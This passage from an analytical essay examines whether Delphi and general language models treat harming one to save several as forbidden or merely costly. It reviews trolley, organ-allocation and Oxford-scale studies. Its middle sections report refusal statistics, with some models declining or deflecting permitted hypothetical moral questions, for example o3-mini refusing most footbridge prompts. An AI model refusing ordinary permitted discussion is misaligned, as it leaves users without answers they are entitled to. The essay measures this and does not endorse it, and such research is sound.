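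On that basis they predicted that Delphi would refuse to pull the switch, but it approved. Its answers to the switch and footbridge cases match those of most of Hauser's volunteers. Delphi can't just be adding up benefits, given these answers, but it could be applying either a large penalty for using a person's body or a constraint against it. It could also be reacting to the word "push", and Fraser's group suspect that the more violent wording made a difference.

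The eight other refusals are less informative because Delphi calls so many acts wrong. It classed 11 of 16 merely unconventional acts as wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. It also condemned the acts in all five stories designed to be disgusting but harmless, such as one about a family eating its dead dog. Its rejection of a sacrifice may therefore reflect a tendency to condemn anything strange or unpleasant. Dilemmas that used the same violent language but described acts most people approve of would have helped to check this.

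Some of the conflict in the table may also come from changes to the model. Fraser's group tested version 1.0.4, after Delphi's team had released updates in response to the first complaints. An early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". The model that approved of genocide may therefore have been trained differently from the one that refused to sacrifice one person.

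### Why running over one to save four doesn't identify a theory

Asking Delphi to compare running over one person to save four with running over four to save one is a poor test of whether it counts lives. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a utilitarian and a deontologist would both call the second act worse. They would disagree about whether the first is permissible.

The four decision rules from earlier make this clearer. Suppose that each killing carries a penalty of 50 under the penalised sum, and that the threshold is 52 lives:

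| Rule | Kill one to save four | Kill four to save one | Less bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sum | 4 − 1 = 3, permitted | 1 − 4 = −3, forbidden | kill one |
| Sum with additive penalty | 3 − 50 = −47, forbidden | −3 − 200 = −203, forbidden | kill one |
| Threshold deontology | forbidden | forbidden | kill one, if more victims make a worse wrong |
| Absolute constraint | forbidden | forbidden | kill one, if more victims make a worse wrong |

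All four rules can produce Delphi's ranking, although only the first permits the killing. Delphi's mode for comparing two actions, which the team took down soon after release, could pick the preferable one but could not reject both. An experimenter would have to ask Delphi about the first act on its own to learn anything about constraints.

Delphi's approval of genocide if it "makes everybody happy" doesn't show that it follows a particular moral theory either. "Everybody" includes the victims, who would not be happy, so a utilitarian who thought about the question would reject its premise. Delphi may have learned that clauses about saving or pleasing people tend to go with better ratings, and given this one too much weight. If "genocide" contributed −5 to a score and "makes everybody happy" contributed 6, the total would be positive without the model having considered anyone's welfare. Adding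 scores for phrases can look like adding up benefits when the phrases mention benefits.

### The human-rights probe

The Delphi team's own rights test sounds closer to the question of constraints. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement between Delphi and the Declaration as evidence of bias.

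Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The failures were concentrated on certain groups, with a rate of 6.07% for identities based on wealth or class, where poor and homeless people fared worst, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", failures fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore be descriptions of a world in which people are denied their rights, rather than opinions that they don't deserve them.

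After the team retrained Delphi with extra judgements, the failure rate was 0.7% with the original wording and 0.1% with "should". This is good evidence that the new version ascribes rights more equally, but not that the rights work as side-constraints, because none of the 8,094 statements sets a right against a benefit to other people. A utilitarian of rights, who would violate one person's rights to prevent several similar violations, could agree with every statement. So could someone who thinks that any right can be overridden if enough people would benefit.

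A model could pass the original probe perfectly and still give up everyone's property for a modest benefit. Researchers could easily extend the probe to test for this by asking whether the government may take a poor person's property if this would make ten other people better off, then a thousand, then a million. Running the same series for rich people would show whether it takes fewer beneficiaries to override the right for some groups than for others.

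### Adding the missing judgements

Jiang and colleagues attribute Delphi's mistakes about genocide to a gap in the Norm Bank, where trade-offs between harms and benefits, such as "mass genocide for greater good", are under-represented. This is plausible, since people write to advice columns about weddings and flatmates, not about whether an atrocity would be justified. Delphi apparently saw few examples in which a good purpose fails to excuse an enormous wrong, though it saw plenty in which a good purpose excuses a small one.

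The Delphi team's first fix was to collect the missing judgements. They selected 78,131 queries from the public demo and showed them to annotators with Delphi's answers. The annotators corrected any answers they thought were wrong, and at least three people judged each query. The team then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and these corrections.

About three quarters of the added queries concerned gender, race or another social identity, and the team measured the improvement with the human-rights probe. They don't report a comparable test on trade-offs. Delphi+ may well reject the genocide queries that annotators corrected, but it's unclear what it learned from them. For example, it might have learned to attach a larger penalty to killing, to attach a special penalty to the word "genocide", or to judge actions more harshly when the phrase "greater good" appears. Telling these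 apart would require testing it on unfamiliar atrocities with unfamiliar benefits.

Seeing Delphi's answer first may also have influenced the annotators. An annotator who would have called an act wrong might accept "it's okay" if the case was at all debatable. This seems unlikely to matter for genocide, but it could matter for trade-offs with smaller harms, where a constraint and a penalty are hardest to tell apart.

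### Combining Delphi with moral rules

For the second repair, the team added principles from outside the data. Twenty years after his 1951 proposal, Rawls had argued that ethics must "work from both ends", using principles to correct common judgements as well as the reverse. The hybrid system combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules, including not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. The rules are based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues chose them to show that the method works, and say that other rules could replace them.

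Given a description of an act, the hybrid works in four steps:

1. It writes paraphrases of the description and splits it into parts, such as the main act and its purpose.
2. It asks Delphi for a verdict on the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another language model infers likely motives and effects, and the system uses words from these inferences to apply Gert's rules.
3. It places all the verdicts in a graph and marks the pairs that conflict logically.
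4. It discards some verdicts to reduce the conflicts, then takes a majority vote among the rest.

The team calls this a "moral constraint graph", but the constraints in the name are logical. They say that certain verdicts shouldn't stand together, not that certain things may not be done to people. To decide what to discard, the system maximises this total:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

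Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if the verdict is discarded, and wᵢ is the verdict's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system discards at least one of the two. Keeping a verdict adds its weight to the score, and resolving a conflict adds 1. Delphi's verdicts on the original and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while Delphi's verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from Gert's rules have a weight of 1.

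The published example is "mass genocide for greater good". Delphi's verdict on this wording appears neutral, but its verdicts on two paraphrases are negative. It rates "mass genocide" alone as negative and "achieve a greater good" as positive. Three rules, which concern killing, impartiality and the general moral tone of the event, are each applied twice and give six more negative verdicts.

To see how the arithmetic can work, suppose that the neutral verdict conflicts with the two negative paraphrases and the six rule verdicts, and that there are no other conflicts:

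| Choice | Weights kept | Conflicts resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every verdict | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Discard the neutral verdict | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Discard the eight verdicts that oppose it | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The system discards the neutral verdict, leaving nine negative and one positive. The majority verdict on the genocide is therefore negative, as in the published result.

But the rule against killing did not act as a side-constraint here. Suppose instead that Delphi had approved of the original and both paraphrases, and that only the two verdicts from "do not kill" opposed them. Leaving the other verdicts aside, keeping all five would earn 9 + 2 = 11 points. Discarding Delphi's three approvals would earn 2 points for the remaining verdicts and 6 for the resolved conflicts, a total of 8. Discarding the two rule verdicts would earn 9 + 6 = 15, the highest total, so the system would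 discard them and approve the genocide.

A side-constraint would rule out the option before any weighing. The team could have come closer to one by giving "do not kill" more weight than all other verdicts combined, but in the hybrid each verdict from that rule has a third of the weight of Delphi's opinion of a paraphrase. Some rules also contain comparisons. One makes an act neutral if the event implies protecting life more strongly than it implies killing, on the grounds that saving lives may justify killing. This is sensible for the bear, but applied to people it would favour the sacrifice in the footbridge case if the description stressed the lives saved strongly enough.

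Jiang and colleagues report that the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, and 2.0% less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. They consider the gain sizeable for a system whose reasoning people can inspect. But the difficult queries were ones that Delphi had found challenging, so the comparison favours any system that makes different mistakes. The result also combines many kinds of query, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from trade-offs. The hybrid's clearest advantage is that a user who gets a strange verdict can look up which rule or paraphrase led to it.

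### Objections to the project, and the replies

Other critics objected to the whole idea. Zeerak Talat and colleagues responded to the first Delphi paper in 2021 and published *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* in 2022. According to Fraser and colleagues, they argued in the 2021 response that machines can't learn morality as a task because it is too complex and open-ended. The Delphi team replied in their 2025 paper that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so machines might at least learn what is widely shared.

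Awad's survey of trolley cases, one of the studies they cite, supports the reply only in part. People ranked the cases in the same order across countries but differed on how acceptable the sacrifice was. A model might therefore learn from almost any population that pushing the man is worse than pulling the switch, but whether it learned that pushing him is forbidden would depend on the population.

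Talat's group also object that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo, which doesn't make it correct. Jiang and colleagues largely accept this. They present Delphi as a description of what certain people, mostly educated white Americans, think, and release the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgements. They also argue that learning from many people's opinions leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing rules would, but admit that no such system can be neutral.

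This reply answers the charge that the team mistook popular opinion for moral truth. It is a weaker answer to the concern that minority opinions disappear from the labels. Fraser's group cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. A majority label would record only the first view. Majority labels would also leave out a minority's view that some act was absolutely forbidden, so a model could miss a constraint that a third of its annotators believed in.

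Another criticism is that Delphi doesn't distinguish moral questions from matters of taste, which its verdict on ketchup seems to confirm. The team included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates them from morality. Even if those psychologists are right, this choice makes constraints harder to learn. "Bad" is the lowest of the three classes, so rudeness and murder can receive the same class label, and only the accompanying phrase can distinguish them. A model trained this way may have trouble learning that a good reason excuses rudeness but not murder.

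Talat's group also point out that a model, unlike a person, has no agency and can't be held accountable for its verdicts. The Delphi team don't answer this directly in the 2025 paper, but they write that the system is not ready to guide people's daily moral decisions. They leave it to theorists and society to debate whether a better successor should ever give such advice.

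## What do language models answer when one person must be harmed to save several?

Delphi's makers trained it to classify acts. General-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude can discuss the same dilemmas at length, but nobody trained them mainly to do so. Their answers are therefore only indirect evidence of what a model can learn from human moral judgements.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) suggested in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* that ChatGPT's answers become more utilitarian as its logical abilities improve. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that generates intermediate steps before answering. Himmelreich (2026) reproduces their figures in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. In the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never answered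 yes to pushing the man, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time.

Pfeffer's team used only one wording of their prompt, in which they named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and demanded a yes or no and the number of people who would die. They acknowledged that they had not varied the wording and called for more research.

### Four models and four wordings

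Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models. Two were ordinary models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version that Pfeffer's team had used) and the smaller GPT-4o-mini (July 2024). The other two were the reasoning models o3-mini (January 2025) and o3 (April 2025), chosen because OpenAI had retired o1-mini.

Himmelreich tried three wordings besides the original. One reversed the order of "yes" and "no", one described the case in full, and one named the case but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The table omits the reversed-order wording and gives the percentage of yes answers in 100 requests.

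| Model | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, permissible? | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |

The switch case gives little support to the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o aren't reasoning models, yet GPT-4o-mini always answered yes to the original wording, and GPT-4o nearly always answered yes to the other two wordings in the table. But GPT-4o-mini's answers may not reflect a view about the trolley, because it also answered yes 91% of the time when Himmelreich asked whether one should *not* pull the lever. The two reasoning models never answered yes to that question, which is consistent with their other answers.

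The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer's team. When the prompt described the case and asked "should I?", o3-mini endorsed the push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while both ordinary models always rejected it. But when the prompt only named the case and asked whether the push was permissible, o3 said yes only 9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%. Both the question and the description changed, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

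The last column is the most relevant because a side-constraint is a claim about what is permissible. On permissibility, GPT-4o and o3 distinguish the switch from the push about as sharply as Hauser's volunteers did, but the other two models don't.

### Refusals and drift

On the original wording of the switch dilemma, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever 14% of the time and no 17% of the time. It declined to answer 21% of the time and discussed the dilemma without reaching a verdict in the remaining 48%. Himmelreich attributes the low yes rate to safety refusals triggered by requests for advice.

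Refusals explain only part of the difference, because the wording also changed GPT-4o's verdicts. If refusals had only replaced yes answers, nearly all the remaining verdicts should have been yes, but only 14 of 31 were. In another variant, which asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 38% of the time and no 59%, with almost no evasion.

On the footbridge case, the reasoning models refused most often. With the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, answered no 12% and yes 2%. Putting "no" before "yes" reduced its refusals to 52% and raised its noes to 46%. Describing the case eliminated the refusals and produced 71% yes. Counting the original refusals as noes would therefore have suggested that o3-mini opposed pushing, although it mostly answered yes when the case was described.

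In the data from Pfeffer's team, o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis 28 times and referred the user to mental health services. Such a refusal may be a sensible response to someone who asks about pushing a person off a bridge, but it doesn't address whether saving five lives justifies the push.

Himmelreich also found that the same version of GPT-4o changed its answers within days. It answered yes to the original switch question in 30% of 1,000 requests on 5 March 2026, but in 14% of 100 requests on 14 March. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 3.5 points and the rate had stayed at about 30% throughout the first session.

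Between the two dates, yes answers fell by 16 points and no answers by 4, while responses without a verdict rose by 20. This suggests that how often the model gave a verdict changed more than which verdict it gave. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model, but did not record the identifier that might have confirmed this. Whatever the cause, a shift this large means that a 15-point difference between two models, each tested once, isn't reliable evidence that their ethics differ.

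### The switch and the push in other models

Other companies' models show a similar contrast. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, tested ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3n-E4B-it and gpt-oss-20b. In the trolley problem, all ten pulled the lever in over 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone, nine chose not to act in more than half of their runs. In the surgeon case, which philosophers use to argue against utilitarianism, the models also let five patients die rather than kill one healthy patient.

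The nine models mostly declined to push even when the researchers told them to follow a utilitarian order of priorities that required it. This is good evidence that they don't just adopt whichever theory the prompt supplies. It is weaker evidence of a constraint, because a constraint has to hold when pushing would save more lives, and the instruction didn't change how many it would save. A model that counts pushing as equal to 50 deaths could refuse to push to save several people, despite the instruction, but still push to save 100.

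Newer models also give different answers about the push. In sample answers from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer that pushing a stranger to save five people is impermissible, while Gemini 3 Flash answers that it is permissible. Gemini's answer has a confidence of five out of five, and the other two have four. A single answer doesn't show how often a model would repeat it, but Gemini's counts against the idea that all recent models have learned the same prohibition.

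### Means and side effects

Fränken and colleagues tested one feature at a time by giving GPT-4 (version 0613) and Claude 2.1 the same ten mild scenarios that people had rated, such as a renovation that closes a park. They sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-4 and five from Claude.

Both models rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable rather than something that would have happened anyway. Neither model's ratings clearly differed between causing harm by acting and allowing it to happen. People's ratings followed the same pattern, and the models' ratings of individual items correlated positively with theirs.

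Within each pair, the basic story stays the same and nobody pushes anyone, so these pairs are better evidence than the trolley cases that a model's answers depend on whether the harm is a means. The relevant scenarios still contain one verbal cue, the phrase "as a means to". If a model was trained on enough moral philosophy, its answers might depend on that phrase rather than on the causal story.

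GPT-4 also wrote the scenarios, but it didn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it had to produce both kinds together, so the researchers had to generate them separately. GPT-4's ratings were therefore sensitive to a distinction that it had trouble applying when writing. Few people think that closing a park for repairs is forbidden whatever the benefit, so these scenarios can show that using harm as a means counts against an action, but can hardly show that it is prohibited.

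### Organs, ventilators and torture

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) covers more serious harms. The researchers took 12 scenarios that earlier studies had put to a total of 1,675 Iranian bilinguals and typed them into the web versions of ChatGPT 4 and Claude Sonnet (apparently 3.5). If a model declined to answer, they asked it to pick an option. Some scenarios required a yes or no answer, and others required a rating of each option from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral).

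| Case | People | ChatGPT | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, switch or do nothing | 27%, 34% and 39% | switch | switch |
| Push a man to save five | 36% yes | no | no |
| Take your son off a ventilator to save five patients | 55.5% yes | yes | yes |
| Use a comatose patient's organs to save five | 24% rated it 1, 18% rated it 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Move five patients into intensive care, so that an elderly woman dies | ratings spread over the scale | 4 | 5 |
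| Torture a kidnapper to find several children | about a quarter to a third rated it 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both models approved of some sacrifices but not others. They rated taking a patient's organs much lower than giving the elderly woman's place in intensive care to others, although one patient dies and five live in each case. Only the first uses the patient's body, so the ratings fit the idea that using a person carries a penalty or violates a constraint. Other differences might also matter, since surgeons are not allowed to take organs without consent, while hospitals sometimes have to ration intensive care.

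People disagreed with one another more than the two models did. More than a third of people would push the man, and nearly a fifth gave the organ removal the highest possible rating. A model that always answers no doesn't reproduce that range of opinion, even if most people agree with its answer.

The format of the question also seems to have affected the answers. ChatGPT approved of taking one's own son off a ventilator to save five patients, but rated the act only 2 out of 7 when a hospital director did it to an unrelated young man. The difference probably arose because the first question asked whether the act was acceptable and the second asked how moral it was, since it would be strange to think that a parent may do this to his child but a hospital director may not do it to a stranger. A slight majority of people also accepted the first act, while most gave the second the lowest rating.

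In one scenario, ChatGPT's ratings don't fit Nozick's picture very well. Rebels threaten a company's staff, and the director can hand one employee over to smugglers, knowing he will not survive the journey, or shoot him, or do nothing. ChatGPT rated the three options 2, 1 and 1, which leaves the director no acceptable choice, whereas Nozick would let the director do nothing. Sonnet's ratings of 3, 2 and 4 are closer to Nozick's view because doing nothing is rated highest.

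With only one rating for each option, it is unclear how stable these differences are. A one-point difference between ChatGPT and Sonnet might disappear in a new chat.

### Scores on the Oxford scale

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models. To reduce the effect of wording, they used six versions of the instructions, including some that reversed the scale, and repeated each ten times. They dropped five of the 30 scores because the model's answers varied too much to have a useful average. These are some of the others, on the scale from 1 to 7:

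| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People (282) | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Of the 11 models with a usable score for acceptance of instrumental harm, nine scored significantly lower than people, Mistral 7B did not differ significantly from people, and Yi 6B scored higher.

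Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models reject instrumental harm but strongly endorse impartial beneficence. They call this an "artificial" morality because it matches neither ordinary people nor any major moral theory. The finding on instrumental harm is well supported, but the one on impartial beneficence applies mainly to the smaller models. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did not differ significantly from people on impartial beneficence, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored significantly lower than people.

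The significance tests make the results look firmer than they are because they treat 240 answers about instrumental harm as separate observations, when these are repeated answers to four statements. The team partly addressed this by writing 90 new statements, which three experts in utilitarianism checked, and giving them to nine of the models. The averages were mostly similar. Llama 3 70B, for instance, scored 1.73 for instrumental harm on the new statements.

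GPT-4's answers on instrumental harm averaged 2.04 with a standard deviation of 1.75, which is large for an average so close to the bottom of the scale. A model that always gave three of the four statements a 1 and the fourth a 5 would have almost the same figures, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. A believer in double effect might answer this way. Other patterns would also produce GPT-4's figures, and only the scores for each statement could show which pattern it followed.

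### Counting lives on the road

Language models are much more likely to choose to save the larger number of people when the question is whom a car should hit. Takemoto first tested four models on Moral Machine dilemmas, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended this to 52 in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. They gave most models 10,000 or 50,000 random dilemmas, each with two outcomes to choose between. They then calculated the same conjoint effects that Awad and colleagues had used for people.

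Most models preferred to save the larger group. The effect of group size on the choice was above 0.9 for versions of GPT-4 from March 2023 to January 2024, where 0.9 means that the model spared the larger group about 95% of the time. The effect was close to 1 for o1-mini and about 0.6 for people.

If the larger group is equally likely to be on either side, a model that never swerved would save it half the time and show an effect of zero. An effect of 0.9 is therefore incompatible with a general rule against redirecting harm onto someone. It doesn't count against a rule about using people as means, which these dilemmas don't test. The result is consistent with the models' answers to the switch case.

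A few models spared the smaller group more often. PaLM 2 and Llama 3.1 8B both had an effect of about −0.3, which means they spared the smaller group roughly 65% of the time. No standard moral theory recommends this, and it seems more likely that the models failed to follow the answer format than that their answers reflect a preference for saving fewer people.

Updates to a model could also reverse a preference. The first release of Gemini 1.5 Flash had an effect of −0.7, favouring passengers, while version 002 had an effect of 0.7, favouring pedestrians. Among open models, larger ones tended to give answers closer to people's. But many models, including GPT-4, exaggerated the preferences they shared with people, so they could side with most people without giving each consideration the same weight.

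### Who should get the kidney?

Organ allocation can test whether a model leaves some facts out of its decision altogether, although it harms nobody in the way that pushing does. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

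Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. The model must give the kidney to the blameless patient, give it to the other, or decide at random. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people chose the blameless patient and 3.2% chose the other. Models using extended reasoning chose the blameless patient 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Most configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every answer.

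The models did rate the patient as responsible for the harmful behaviour, at 4.43 out of 5 on a related set of cases, compared with 4.42 for people. But they gave 5.6 out of 7 to the claim that deciding on the basis of responsibility is unfair, while people gave it 3.9. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the blameless patient, and GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the other patient in about 20% of trials.

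Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a commitment to equal treatment, which would resemble a side-constraint, as does people's wish that cars ignore sex. That may be right, but adding up benefits gives the same answer here. The two patients in the scenario have equal medical prospects, so one life is saved either way and a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either patient.

A case with unequal benefits would help to separate the two explanations. The hip-replacement case comes close, because smoking complicates recovery from surgery. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose at random in every kidney and lung case, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. That looks more like attention to the expected benefit than a refusal to consider smoking. Across all the models, the non-smoker got the hip replacement 23% of the time and the kidney 16% of the time, a difference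 that was not statistically significant. Most models kept choosing at random even when there was a medical reason not to, which favours the equal-treatment interpretation.

### Context can change the verdict without changing the harm

If a model has a constraint, emphasising the benefits of breaking it shouldn't change the model's answers much. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this on 22 models. They started from 302 dilemmas in which the model has to keep or break a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them.

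They then rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family members. The available actions and the main outcomes stayed the same. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule, and newer models tended to keep it more often. But the rewritten versions made nearly all of them more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models, though some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to suffering and family. In a survey of 132 people, spelling out the benefits shifted answers by 8.3 points, and making the victims family members shifted them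 by 12.2.

The models that kept the rules most strictly shifted by about as many percentage points as the others, which is a larger change in log-odds because they started from a lower rate of rule-breaking. Moving from 5% to 15% raises the log-odds of breaking a rule by 1.21, compared with 0.40 for a move from 45% to 55%. So a low rate of rule-breaking doesn't show that a model's rules are firm.

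These are averages over many dilemmas, so a model could reject killing innocent people whatever the benefits but accept lying when the benefits are clear. The hostage case also involves killing a kidnapper, which many people who believe in constraints would allow. The experiment makes the benefits more noticeable without making them larger, so it can't show how large they must be to justify breaking a rule.

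Discussion between copies of a model had a similar effect in the experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues, though its size varied widely. The shift towards accepting direct harm, in log-odds, was 1.65 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.23 for Qwen3 32B, 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.69 for QwQ, 0.68 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.57 for GPT-4.1. If a model working alone had a 20% chance of rating a sacrifice above the middle of the scale, a shift the size of Gemma's would raise that chance to 57%, and one the size of GPT-4.1's would raise it to 31%.

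Since the dilemmas and the number of lives at stake stayed the same throughout the discussion, an absolute constraint shouldn't weaken. But the ratings measure acceptability on a scale from 1 to 7, so a shift from 1 to 2 might still leave the act forbidden.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) puts five model agents in a simulation where their decisions have consequences. The agents share a lake and vote on a law that removes one of them to save the lake. They volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time when one sentence was added to the prompt, and 2.5% of the time when a different sentence was added.

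The agents' attitude to removing another agent is more relevant to constraints. When they were told that the removed agent would not survive, their approval of the removal fell by only about 10 points on average, though it fell by more in three of the eight models. A model that treated killing as forbidden should have changed its vote far more often. But the victim is a simulated agent, and a model might reasonably care less about deleting one than about killing a person.

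### Which tests for a constraint have researchers run?

Researchers can test whether a model follows a constraint against harming someone or only weighs that harm against the benefits. They can change how the victim comes to harm, raise the number of people saved, or ask whether an agent may kill one person to prevent several other killings.

Most models tested in these studies accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, so their verdicts don't come from simply counting lives. But o3-mini endorsed the push in most of its answers to one wording of the dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash called it permissible. Fränken's experiment is the best controlled, but it tested only two old models, on mild harms.

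None of the trolley experiments raises the number of people saved. Himmelreich always sets one life against five, so GPT-4o's refusal to push is equally consistent with an absolute constraint and with a large penalty that saving enough people could outweigh. GPT-4o endorsed the push once in 1,000 requests with the original wording, which corresponds to log-odds of −6.9. If each additional life saved raised the log-odds by 0.1, GPT-4o would endorse the push half the time once it saved 74 people. With an increase of 0.001 per life, the push would have to save about 6,900.

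The closest test of a larger benefit is the Oxford statement about torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb from killing hundreds, but Marraffini and colleagues report it only as part of an average with three other statements. A direct test would need only different numbers in place of "five" in the wording Himmelreich describes, and 100 requests per number would be enough to reveal a large change.

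In the rebel scenario, which comes close to the third comparison, the director can shoot one employee to stop the rebels from killing others. A model whose ratings favoured fewer killings would rate shooting the employee above doing nothing. ChatGPT gave both a 1, and Sonnet gave shooting a 2 and doing nothing a 4. Sonnet's answer is consistent with a constraint, a penalty that applies only to the director's own act, or a general tendency not to endorse shooting anyone. The researchers would have needed a second version, in which a flood threatens the same people, to test whether it matters that the threatened deaths are murders.

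## Do the reasons that language models give match their verdicts?

Researchers can ask a model that refuses to push a man off a bridge why it refuses. If it replied that no number of lives would justify using him this way, and if this really explained the refusal, researchers would no longer have to infer a constraint from its yes-or-no answers. But stated reasons can be wrong. In Cushman's 2006 experiments, fewer than a third of people could explain why they had judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Language models learn from many moral arguments, so they may produce a good argument for a verdict that has some other cause.

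### Sixteen kinds of reason

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected 425,600 answers from 85 models to see which reasons the models give. They wrote 640 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine survey and asked each model which of two groups a car should save. Each group had one to five people, who could differ in age, sex, social status or fitness. In one version of the prompt, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision, and in the other they asked for the decision first.

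After reading about 100 answers, the team listed 16 reasons and sorted them by ethical theory:

| Classed as consequentialist | Classed as deontological |
|---|---|
| save the most lives | treat everyone as morally equal |
| save whoever will live longest | pick at random |
| save whoever will contribute most to society | save the more vulnerable |
| save whoever has already contributed most | save the underprivileged |
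| save whoever has more dependents | put the innocent before wrongdoers |
| save whoever is stronger and likelier to survive | follow the law |
| save whoever will inspire others most | favour humans over animals |
| save the weaker, so that everyone is likelier to survive | count the welfare of animals |

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the reasoning and listed the reasons in it, starting with the most relevant. The team compared its labels with those of two graduate students and got an F1 score of 0.820. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found, and a perfect score is 1. One student labelled 64 answers and the other labelled eight. All of these answers came from two models, so the team had little evidence of how well the judge labelled answers from the other 83 models.

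The study's main score is the consequentialist share of the reasons minus the deontological share. It runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist). The first reason listed has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Suppose the judge finds "save the most lives", which is consequentialist, followed by "treat everyone as morally equal" and "save the more vulnerable", which are deontological. The weights add up to 11/6, so the consequentialist share is 1 ÷ (11/6) = 0.55, the deontological share is 0.45, and the score is 0.09. If all three reasons counted equally, the score would be 1/3 − 2/3 = −0.33, so the choice of weights can change which theory an answer seems to favour.

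The average scores were:

| Reasoning given | All dilemmas | Age | Sex | Social status | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the decision | 0.052 | 0.364 | −0.143 | −0.042 | 0.028 |
| after the decision | 0.230 | 0.576 | −0.003 | 0.103 | 0.243 |

Reasoning before the decision was close to evenly split but slightly consequentialist, with an average of 0.052, although according to the paper's abstract it tends to favour deontological principles. If every reason belonged to one theory or the other, about 53% of the reasons before the decision would be consequentialist, compared with about 62% in the explanations that models gave afterwards. Reasoning before the decision was therefore more deontological than the later explanations, but it leaned towards deontology only in the dilemmas about sex and social status.

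Some of the difference may come from the prompt's wording. Models told to decide first still tended to reason first if the prompt called the reasoning a "scratchpad", so the team changed the word to "reasoning" in the decide-first prompt only.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not score significantly higher or lower overall. But they gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups were unequal in size, and more deontological ones when the groups were equal.

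### Deontological reasons without constraints

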